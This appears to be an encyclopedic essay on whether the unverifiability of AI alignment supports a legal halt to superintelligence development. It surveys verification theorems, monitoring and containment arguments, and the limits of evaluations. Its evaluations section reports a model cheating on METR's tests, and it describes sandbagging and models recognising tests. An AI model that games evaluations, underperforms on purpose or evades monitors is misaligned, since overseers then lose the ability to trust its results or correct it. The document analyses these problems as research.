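# Unverifiable AI Alignment as an Argument for Halting Development Instead of Regulating It

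## The argument from unverifiable alignment to a halt

An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its developers, or humanity at large, intend, including in situations it has not met before. Some people who expect disaster from advanced AI argue that nobody can verify this in a system much more capable than humans. If so, a law that allowed only safe systems would be unenforceable, because regulators could not tell which systems to allow. A ban on building such systems at all would not have this problem. Proponents of this argument therefore want a halt, meaning a legal stop to AI development beyond some level, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. They chiefly want to prevent superintelligence, which is AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

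### How developers train a model, and why good behaviour is not alignment

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in a repetitive mathematical structure. A fairly simple algorithm then has the model predict the next word of a text, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to make that error slightly smaller, repeating this over trillions of words. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call such systems "grown, not crafted" in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a sceptical review of the book, accepts this part of its argument. Engineers can read ordinary software, but nobody can work out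 how a model will behave by looking at 500 billion weights.

Researchers can sometimes find features in a model's weights that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, and activate those features. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from MIRI's governance team, but add that no one can predict with any certainty how a model would act in circumstances unlike its training, or adjust its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal.

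So developers judge a model largely by what it does, and the same conduct can come from different goals. ("Goal" need not imply feelings. A chess program protects its queen because doing so wins games, and Yudkowsky and Soares mean no more than that when they write of a machine "wanting" something.)

Let a reward function R(s, a) score each action a in each situation s, and suppose that an agent always takes the action with the highest score. An observer who sees only the actions cannot recover R. A constant R fits any behaviour, because every action ties for first place, and if R fits, so does cR + k for any positive c and any k. The ambiguity that matters for safety is that two functions, R₁ and R₂, can put the same action first in every situation anyone has observed and different actions first elsewhere. Suppose that R₁ rewards true reports and R₂ rewards reports that the reader will approve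 of. As long as the reader can check each report and approves only of true ones, both functions favour the truth, so past reports cannot show which one the agent is following. The two functions favour different reports once the agent knows things that the reader cannot check.

Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collects results of this kind while discussing machines that try to learn human values from human behavior. The results also apply, up to a point, to people trying to infer a machine's goals from its behavior. But a trained network need not contain anything like an explicit reward function, and researchers can also choose their test situations and examine the weights. The results describe a difficulty but do not prove that it is impossible to overcome.

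Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with an analogy from evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures that survive and reproduce, yet it produced people who crave ice cream. Training that selects for helpful and honest answers might likewise produce a system with strange goals that become apparent only in a new environment. Kraus objects that no engineer paused evolution periodically to run clever test cases, whereas AI companies can do this with training.

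### Two meanings of "verify"

People in this debate use "verify" for two different activities. Alignment verification means establishing, to a stated degree of confidence, that a particular AI system is aligned. Compliance verification means establishing that companies or states are obeying a law or treaty, for instance by inspecting data centres.

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" of March 2023 uses "verifiable" in the compliance sense. It asks for a pause that is "public and verifiable", meaning that outsiders should be able to see that the laboratories have stopped. Senator Bernie Sanders quotes this request in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill. Scher and colleagues also use "verification" for locating chips and checking what is running on them. Yampolskiy, by contrast, uses "unverifiability" to describe the AI software.

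The case for a halt requires that alignment be impossible to verify, at least for now, but that inspectors can verify compliance with the halt. Both can be true. An inspector who cannot tell whether a reactor design is safe can still see whether anyone is building the reactor.

### The four premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. **Unverifiability.** No existing method can verify that an AI system far more capable than people is aligned.
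2. **Enforceability.** A regulator can enforce a rule that permits only safe systems only if it can tell safe systems from unsafe ones.
3. **Irreversibility.** One unsafe superintelligence could cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo, so correcting violations afterwards comes too late.
4. **Checkable halt.** Inspectors can check a ban on building such systems, because building them needs chips and facilities that inspectors can find.

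Conclusion: governments should halt the development of such systems instead of trying to regulate them into safety.

Premises 1 and 2 together rule out the policy most people would favor, which is to allow safe systems and stop the rest. Governments often regulate products without first establishing which are safe. They allow a product to be sold, monitor it, and recall it or fine the maker if it does harm. Premise 3 rules out this approach too. The argument needs premise 4 because an unverifiable ban would be no better than an unverifiable safety standard.

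To accept the conclusion, someone who grants all four must also believe that the danger is large enough to justify giving up whatever good the systems might have done. In support of this, Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction at around 10%, and that societies take stringent precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks hundreds of times less likely.

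Their support for premise 2 is less direct. "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values, including regulators", they write. Strictly, this is about making aligned systems, not recognising them. The same is true of a comparison in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which says that an international collaboration of alchemists can no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist can. In principle, competent inspectors could recognise a safe superintelligence even if nobody knew how to make one. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this is the case in practice, writing in a passage that Kraus quotes that "humans simply can't tell" which proposed solutions to the alignment problem are right.

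That denial is easy to overlook because the book's main thesis is much stronger. The two restate it on the page announcing their *March to Stop Superintelligence*, where they say that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Somebody convinced of that doesn't need a premise about verification, because they already believe the system is unsafe. The argument from unverifiability requires less. It would hold even if the first superintelligence turned out to be harmless, as long as nobody could have known that beforehand.

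### Where the critics disagree

Kraus doubts premises 1 and 3. Against premise 1, Kraus suggests that near-future AI systems might be capable enough to help with alignment research and still safe enough to use, and that developers could use each generation to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on an AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first AI strong enough to do it, much as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus answers that they assume a sharp break between weak and strong systems without showing that there will be one.

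The objection to premise 3 is that intelligence is not the same as power. Cheap models could read through a more capable system's memory and emails for signs of malice. Companies and biology laboratories could tighten their security. Billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents, might stand in the way of any one system. These points count against the book's certainty more than against the argument from unverifiability, because Kraus also writes that no one yet knows how difficult alignment will be (which is close to what premise 1 asserts) and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

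Advocates of licensing must reject premise 2. Scher and colleagues list tight government regulation and licensing among the rival plans. If premise 1 is true, an authority that licensed the most advanced systems would be relying on something short of verified alignment, such as test results or security precautions, and its defenders must hold that this is good enough. Sanders's data-centre bill makes a similar assumption, even though it proposes a moratorium. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed, among other things, a law under which the federal government reviews AI products before release to ensure that they are safe. If premise 1 is true, it is unclear how reviewers could do that for a superintelligence.

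Some of the most specific doubts about premise 4 come from its defenders. Scher and colleagues concede that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters of chips.

According to Marketing AI Institute, the policy analyst Dean Ball raised another difficulty when he asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building one. If the proof requires the finished system, a halt that lasts "until it is safe" will never end. Someone can accept all four premises and still raise this objection.

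### How the position developed

The word "unverifiability" entered the discussion from mathematics. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, starts from the checking of proofs. A proof is only as trustworthy as the person or program that checked it, and each checker needs checking in turn, so the probability that the proof is correct can rise but never reach certainty. The same problem applies to software, and it is worse for AI, which learns new behaviour and acts in situations its makers did not foresee. Yampolskiy concluded that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

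He did not call for a ban in that paper, and its reasoning would not have supported one. He ruled out only 100% verification, and said that probabilistic methods should give people as much assurance as they are willing to spend resources on. If that were true of alignment, regulators could base their decisions on such methods.

By 2020 Yampolskiy had rejected the view that partial safety is enough. *On Controllability of AI* accepts that people can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that "safer AI" is attainable. But he wrote that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake. The step from imperfect verification to unacceptable risk therefore depends on how much is at stake, not on the mathematics alone. Formal work has continued, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal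 verifier can certify every case in which a system complies with a policy.

The demand to stop reached a wide public in 2023. The signatories of the March letter asked laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought this far too little. In an article for TIME that month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and for the shutdown of the large computer clusters where companies refine their most powerful models. MIRI, which he co-founded, had begun as a technical research group. From mid-2023 it turned towards policy and public communication, as Barnett and Scher (2025) recount in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

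In October 2025, the year the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg covered on the 22nd in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. It has more than 71,000 signatures, including those of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The institute also released an American poll in which 64% of respondents said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The statement does not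 use the words "verify" or "alignment", but it is hard to see how scientists could reach such a consensus without some way of verifying alignment.

### Permanent, conditional and modest versions

Supporters of a halt differ over what, if anything, should end it.

Stop AI, an American civil-resistance group, wants a permanent halt. In its proposal, it argues that no experiment could show that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever, "so we should never build it". The ban would cover any general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4. But the lack of such proof does not justify a ban on its own. No experiment can show that a bridge will stand forever either, and people still build bridges. If AI is different, that is because of premise 3, since people survive a bridge collapse and can build a better bridge.

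Yampolskiy asks for a conditional pause but expects it to be permanent. In a 2026 interview on Brian Keating's podcast *Into the Impossible*, he called for a pause in developing frontier models, the most advanced ones, until someone solves the problem of control. He said that if he is right that the problem has no solution, the moratorium "becomes a permanent ban", and that he will be happy if he is wrong. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Scientific American, goes further and presents his work as having established that the problem has no solution.

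Yudkowsky and Soares advocate a halt until people can build smarter-than-human AI safely, though they are sometimes thought to want a permanent ban. They write that humanity should build it eventually, and they recommend investing in the enhancement of adult human intelligence as a way of getting there. In an earlier passage that Yampolskiy reproduces, Yudkowsky said that by "impossible" he had only ever meant "I can't see any way to do that", not that there was a mathematical proof from stated axioms. Barnett and Scher, their colleagues at MIRI, also want a conditional halt. They propose a global moratorium until the field reaches "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. The Statement on Superintelligence, as worded, is conditional too.

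Some signatories read it more modestly. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, said in a comment that Hardin quotes, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers say it might cause human extinction. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official of the US National Security Council, wrote that nobody should unleash such a technology until its developers and funders know that it cannot escape human control.

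The modest version lets a company go ahead once it has produced strong evidence. How much this differs from a halt depends on premise 1. If nobody can verify the alignment of a superintelligence, and strong evidence means anything close to verification, no company could meet the requirement, and Russell's safety rule would stop the same projects as Yudkowsky's moratorium. If companies can produce such evidence, the modest version amounts to licensing with a strict standard. People who disagree about premise 1 can therefore sign the same statement and expect it to have quite different effects.

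Legislators have also mixed the versions. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill that Sanders announced in September 2026 combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI. According to Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal regulator has rules and processes for reviewing models.

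### Reasons that do not depend on verification

Many people who want a halt have reasons that would still apply if alignment could be verified. Barnett and Scher list misuse, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in alongside the loss of control over AI. The preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedoms before extinction. Stop AI expects mass unemployment and the destruction of democracy. Sanders's data-centre bill would pause construction until there were laws to prevent job displacement and to stop new data centres from raising household electricity bills or worsening climate change.

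Others appeal to the common interest of states. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state gains from a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty, and that governments should therefore be able to agree on a prohibition. Miotti (2026) argues much the same in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Both are concerned with uncontrollable AI, so their arguments are closer to the argument from unverifiability than Sanders's data-centre bill is.

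Concentration of power has less to do with unverifiable alignment than the other risks do. Scher and colleagues warn that an aligned superintelligence might give its developer unrivalled economic and military power, and that on the present course between one and ten people might control it. A perfect method of verifying alignment would not prevent this, and might make it worse, because those people would then know that they could safely turn the system on.

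## Proof: what mathematics says about certifying an AI system

Premise 1 covers only existing methods. Some supporters of a halt go further and cite mathematical theorems to argue that no method could ever verify the alignment of a superintelligence. If they are right, the quality of today's tests matters little. The theorems are real, and most of them derive from one that the mathematician H. G. Rice published in 1953.

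### Rice's theorem, and a program that might open a safe

Rice's theorem is about what programs do, such as whether they ever print the number 7, rather than features of their code, such as its length. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can always determine in finite time whether an arbitrary program has it. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. "Never does harm" is a behavioural property, once somebody has defined harm, so the theorem covers it.

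The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it for every program. If such an algorithm, D, existed, someone could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to predict whether that program would stop when run on its own code. If D predicts that it would stop, G loops forever. If D predicts that it would run forever, G stops. When G is run on its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G, which contradicts the assumption that D is right about every program.

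To get from stopping to harm, imagine an AI assistant that writes programs, and a gatekeeper who must decide from the code whether each may run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses this set-up with a very simple rule: a program must never open the safe. Let M be any program and w any input, and consider this one:

```
run M on input w, sealed off from the outside world
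if that run ever finishes, open the safe
```

For any program M and input w, one can write a second program that simulates M on w, opens the safe if M stops, and otherwise never opens it. A gatekeeper who could tell, for every program, whether it will ever open the safe could therefore tell whether any M stops on any w. Turing proved that no method can do this for every M and w.

Some programs of this form are easy to judge. If M looks for a whole number whose square is at least a million, it stops at 1,000 and the safe opens. But M could search the even numbers, from 4 upwards, for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, but searches up to 4 × 10¹⁸ have found no counterexample. So no one knows whether this program is safe, even though it is only a few lines long and easy to read.

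If the gatekeeper runs programs for long enough, it will catch every one that opens the safe, but no amount of running will clear all the others, because a program still running might open it at the next step. Pérez-Acle proves that no rulebook can list exactly the safe programs if a machine must be able to check the evidence for each entry in finite time. Pérez-Acle also constructs, for any given rulebook, a program that the rulebook will miss. This program searches for evidence, under that rulebook, that it is itself safe, and opens the safe if it finds any. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program cannot certify this one, so the search never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program need not be exotic, and it is only about as long as the rulebook's checker.

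### From programs to superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021) applied this reasoning to AI. Its program HaltHarm runs any given program and then harms humans, so it does harm exactly when that program halts. This proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and every state of the world D, whether R acting on D will harm humans.

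The step to superintelligence needs an extra assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues suppose that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program, and they infer that nobody can compute how to contain it. This doesn't follow, because a machine that runs any program it receives in isolation and then discards the result is as general as a computer can be, yet it plainly never opens the safe. HaltHarm is hard to judge because whether it does harm depends on the outcome of its simulation, and the ability to simulate programs does not create that dependence. Their definition of containment is also strict, since it requires a strategy to block the machine whenever it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. A strategy that sometimes blocks harmless actions as a precaution does not count.

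Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes their use of Rice's theorem more generally. Fox develops a formal theory of traits people might want in a machine, such as being contained or being moral, and finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. Deciding such questions may therefore be possible, although Fox agrees that certainty about any particular system is a very high bar because it requires a formal proof.

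Yampolskiy's claims go beyond computability. In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) argues that nobody can monitor an advanced AI system well enough to predict some of its capabilities before they appear. He defines monitorability formally, as a mapping from each state of the input to the sets of advanced capabilities that might follow, but his reasons for thinking it unattainable are informal. People react far more slowly than machines, complex systems behave in ways that their parts do not suggest, and some of an advanced system's solutions may be beyond human understanding. He writes that accurate monitoring is "likely to be impossible". A reasonable person could share this forecast, but it is not a theorem, and the Scientific American article that presented his work as having settled the matter claimed too much.

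### What a proof about one program looks like

The main reply to these arguments is that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but certifying a particular program doesn't require one. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), which argues on the side of impossibility, gives the example of a sorting algorithm, which people trust because somebody has proved that it works, not because it has sorted a lot of lists.

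A program can sort a list by taking the items one at a time and inserting each into its place among those already taken. A short proof shows that this works however long the list is. After one item, the sorted part is trivially in order. If it is in order after k items, it is still in order after k + 1, because the program puts the new item after every item that is no larger and before every item that is larger. Each step leaves one item fewer to insert, so the program eventually finishes, with the whole list in order.

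Those few sentences cover infinitely many lists. Sorting every list correctly is a behavioural property, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it. This particular program can still be proved correct because its author chose a method that works for a reason, and that reason can be written down as a proof.

Engineers use the same idea in practice. The Linux operating system accepts small extension programs from outside, but a built-in checker admits only those it can prove safe. The checker also rejects some safe programs, so programmers write in a style it can verify.

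Even here, proof has limits. A program might search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and open the safe only if it finds one. It will presumably never open the safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem those axioms cannot prove this unless they are contradictory. A designer who wants a checkable program can avoid writing that one.

The more serious trouble is that nobody chose the method by which a trained network does its job, so nobody can state the reason that a proof would need. Sorting also has a specification that fits in a sentence, and alignment does not. Alfonseca and colleagues make a version of this point. They accept that formal verification works for restricted jobs like train scheduling, but think that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not live within the restrictions. (They also object that such a machine's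 code would be in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any computation. So is the code of nearly every sorting program.)

So a proof that no method works for every program doesn't prove that no method works for a particular AI system. Several recent papers try to close that gap.

### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal's central argument is that a checker can have any two of the properties of soundness, completeness and tractability, but not all three, if alignment means behaving well on an open-ended range of inputs. A checker is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system.

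| Give up | What a checker can still do | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Give exact answers about a network over a bounded range of inputs | Running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network |
| Completeness | Prove quickly that a system behaves well over a stated range of inputs | No verdict outside that range, and some aligned systems fail |
| Soundness | Estimate quickly, from tests, how likely misbehaviour is | Some misaligned systems pass |

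Part of Agarwal's argument again uses Rice's theorem, but Agarwal notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to today's language models, because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and finite numerical precision. A 2017 result about ordinary neural networks does apply. It shows that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it in reasonable time in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

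The rest of the argument is about evidence, and Agarwal illustrates it with a toy system. The system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A tester who tries no input in that interval cannot tell them apart. More tests can narrow the gaps between tested inputs, but n tests always leave an untested interval at least 1/(n + 1) wide.

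This is a good argument about testing, but it fails as an argument about verification in general, which is how Agarwal presents it. By Agarwal's own definition, a verifier receives the system itself, and anyone who can read the value of θ can compare it with 0.05. The sorting proof is likewise finite evidence about an infinite range of inputs, obtained by reading the code. An experiment that Agarwal offers as confirmation has a similar flaw. A standard method proved that a tiny network with two inputs behaved as intended on regions covering up to 49% of the intended range, but became inconclusive from 64%. That method works from the weights and makes no test queries. It failed because of a weakness in the method itself, whose estimates get looser over larger regions.

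Under the trilemma, a regulator who permits only safe systems needs a checker that is sound and reasonably fast, but it can be incomplete. The rule would then also block safe systems whose developers cannot prove they are safe. A ban is the extreme case of such a checker. It rejects every system, so it never certifies a misaligned one, and it takes no time. The theorems allow many possible checkers between a ban and a perfect verifier, but they don't settle whether any of these would approve an AI system worth having.

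### How much safety costs to check

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that perfect safety is computationally hard to verify. Given a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, one can build an AI policy that acts safely on an input exactly when that input makes the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ⁿ combinations of values. A bad combination is easy to confirm once somebody has found it, but nobody knows a quick way to rule them all out for every formula. Verifying perfect safety is what computer scientists call a coNP-complete problem.

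Few people demand perfection, so Yao extends the result to non-zero error rates and says that it covers a standard of one failure in a billion. It mostly doesn't. The theorem requires a tolerance below the smallest non-zero error rate that the system could possibly have, which is perfection under another name. If the inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, the smallest possible rate is one in 2ⁿ. Once n passes 30, or about four characters of text, that is already less than one in a billion, so the theorem has no bearing on Yao's own standard. For random inputs, about three billion tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion. That is expensive but possible, as long as the system behaves in use as it did in the tests. (Yao also argues that safe policies take up zero volume in the space of all policies, although 0.372% of Yao's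 own sample of 50,000 random ones met the safety threshold.)

Yao's defence of worst-case reasoning deserves more attention than the theorems. Yao argues that a capable AI system searches for loopholes, so it will find the rare input that defeats a safety measure. This is a strong reason to care about the worst input to a given system, but complexity theorists use "worst case" to mean the system that is hardest to check. An AI system can be very good at finding loopholes without being hard to check. It becomes hard to check if whoever wrote it was trying to defeat the checker.

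In Pérez-Acle's simulations, only 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs ever broke the rule about the safe, and running each program for 128 steps caught all of those that did. Against programs written to defeat a particular checker, every checker that stopped short of the full time limit failed. Random programs of up to 24 instructions are a poor model of an AI system, but the contrast suggests that it matters who or what produced the system being checked. If a misaligned AI that understood the checker had written its own successor, the pessimistic theorems would describe the situation fairly well.

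### Systems that rewrite themselves

Even a perfect certificate describes a system at only one moment. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a certificate remains valid when the system modifies itself. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version into the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether Φ preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, this time applied to the property "keeps its status under Φ", and assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a developer could avoid this result by allowing only a fixed list of harmless changes, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement.

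Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the theorem that even someone who knows the present version is safe has no general way to predict whether the next one will be, and hence that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. An example in the same paper shows that this does not follow. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and Φ deletes every answer except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, which is easy to predict. Only the present version's safety is undecidable. The conclusion does hold for some other kinds of self-modification, in which Φ makes the next version's behaviour depend on whether an unrelated program stops.

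Gumbau Mezquita thinks another AI could not do the supervising. A supervisor as capable as the system it supervised would need its own supervisor, and so on without end, while a weaker one would see only part of the system's behaviour and miss violations elsewhere. The argument against weaker supervisors applies only if they judge by watching. A proof checker can be far simpler than the program whose proof it checks, and engineers already use this in proof-carrying code, where whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. Gumbau Mezquita objects that an AI working under such a rule could not take safe actions whose proofs were too long or complex for the checker, but this would make the AI less useful without making it less safe.

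Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, raises a related problem about self-improving systems. Suppose an AI called Deep Thought 1.0 acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and its task is to design a more powerful successor. To rely on everything the successor proves, it would have to prove that all of it is true. It cannot do this if both versions reason in the same consistent formal system, because by Löb's theorem such a system cannot in general prove its own soundness. It is still possible to prove particular facts about the successor's code, as in the sorting example.

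### Machines that always stop

Since the trouble starts with programs that may run forever, one response is not to build any. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo and colleagues propose restricting AI architectures to finite machines that are certain to stop. If every run ends and there are only finitely many possible inputs, somebody could in principle check them all, and neither Turing's nor Rice's theorem stands in the way. (Stopping is not itself a form of safety, since a machine can do its damage first and stop afterwards.)

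Gumbau Mezquita concedes the point for any fixed machine, but gives two answers. One is that a self-modifying system needs a certificate covering whichever finite machine it becomes next, and that no algorithm can even list all the statements that hold in every finite structure, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But this answer shifts the question from one machine to all machines, as Alfonseca and colleagues did. Melo and colleagues can reply that they only want to certify the machines they build.

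The other answer is about computing time, and it is harder to dismiss. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions, and no computer will ever go through them all. A language model that reads just 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has far more possible inputs, about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Pérez-Acle states the difficulty precisely. If every program must finish within T steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program for T steps. No checker that is always right can be much faster on every program, because someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker can be right about that program only by taking so long that the program runs out of time before it can act on the prediction.

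So a guarantee of halting makes an impossible task possible in principle, though usually still hopeless for large systems. The sorting program can be verified because its structure allows a short proof; knowing that it always halts would not be enough.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, is the most developed plan for giving advanced AI that kind of structure. The plan has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system either meets the specification or has at most a certain probability of violating it.

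Suppose an AI designs the control software for an electricity grid. The world model would be a set of equations for how power flows when lines fail or demand jumps, and the specification might be that the frequency always stays within set limits. Engineers would not need to understand or trust the AI, because they would rely on the proof about its software. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the verifier may reject any software that comes without a proof it can check.

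The usual objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. If the equations leave out how the grid's operators will respond to a message from the AI, the proof doesn't cover the effects of that message. Agarwal argues more generally that a proof helps only if the verified network is the deployed system and the verified specification captures what people want. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), which describes machine-checked certificates for software built around language models, provides a small example of the problem. One kind of certificate was never wrong where its central assumption held. The assumption held in 98–100% of cases on long paragraphs, but in only 20–30% on short adversarial queries.

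Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that better modelling will not remove the problem. Suppose an AI helps a drug company optimise how two proteins bind, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes dangerous. To predict this, a world model would have needed facts that did not yet exist. Writing a specification is no easier, because people disagree about values and change their minds, partly under the influence of AI itself, so there may be no fixed target to write down.

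These objections are strongest against a certificate that a system is aligned in general. They are weaker against a certificate that it keeps a power grid within set limits, because engineers know the physics and can specify what they want. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore looks more promising for getting certain jobs done safely than for showing that a general-purpose superintelligence is aligned, which is what premise 1 is about.

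### What the theorems contribute to the case for a halt

The theorems show that no regulator will ever have a machine that accepts any AI system from any developer and always returns a correct verdict within a reasonable time. They therefore rule out one policy, which is regulation that depends on such a machine.

However, Rice's theorem applies to the programs on a phone as much as to the superintelligence that MIRI fears. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is sensible, but it rests on what such a system might do and how well it might hide it, not on computability theory.

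The theorems also don't support a halt over other responses. Haider concludes from the same results that people should give up on perfect containment and manage risk instead. Großmann wants political and institutional measures alongside technical ones. Yao lists three options: limit capability, accept some risk that nobody can verify, or find new methods. Only the first resembles a halt. MIRI demands a halt until people can build such systems safely, which would make little sense if mathematics permanently ruled out building them safely.

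Supporters of a conditional halt are therefore better off without claiming that verification is impossible in principle. Premise 1 as stated is enough for their argument, and the mathematics supports it more modestly. A proof of alignment would need a precise specification and a system with enough structure to reason about, and nobody has supplied either for a large trained model. Without a proof, a developer can only offer evidence from testing the model and examining its internals.

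## Evidence: what tests and inspection can show

AI companies test each major model before releasing it and publish the results in a document called a system card. These tests, or evaluations, measure both what a model can do, such as find security holes in software, and what it tends to do, such as lie when that would help it finish a task. Premise 1 is mainly about tendencies, but ability matters too, because a model incapable of serious damage is safe whatever its goals are.

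### What a test can establish

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can only set a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a computer during a test clearly has that ability, but one that fails may just have been given the wrong tools. The paper's best example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. The Naptime project then gave the model better scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several tries. Nobody had retrained the model, so the first result had understated its ability by a factor of at least 14.

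Developers still accept the general point for models much newer than GPT-4 Turbo. In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, OpenAI writes that more prompting, further training or different scaffolding could bring out behaviour that neither its own tests nor its partners' tests had found.

The lower bound is less secure than Barnett and Thiergart suggest, because a model can get a good score by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete on its own. According to OpenAI, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating so often that it did not consider its estimate for that model robust. Test scores can therefore overstate a model's abilities as well as understate them.

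Companies also use tests as an early warning. They expect a milder "precursor" ability to appear before the dangerous one, giving them time to add safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart object that nothing guarantees this order. The two abilities might appear together, or the gap between them might be shorter than the gap between tests.

They are more optimistic about misuse by people. To rule it out, testers only have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses of a model, which is a difficult but clear target. Testers have no such target for a misaligned model, which might make better use of its own abilities than any tester could. It might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Some testers set up situations in which a model seems to have the chance to do harm unobserved. If the model takes the chance, they have learned something important, but if it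 doesn't, it may be aligned or it may have recognised the test.

### Counting clean runs

If a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So passing all n tests gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses.

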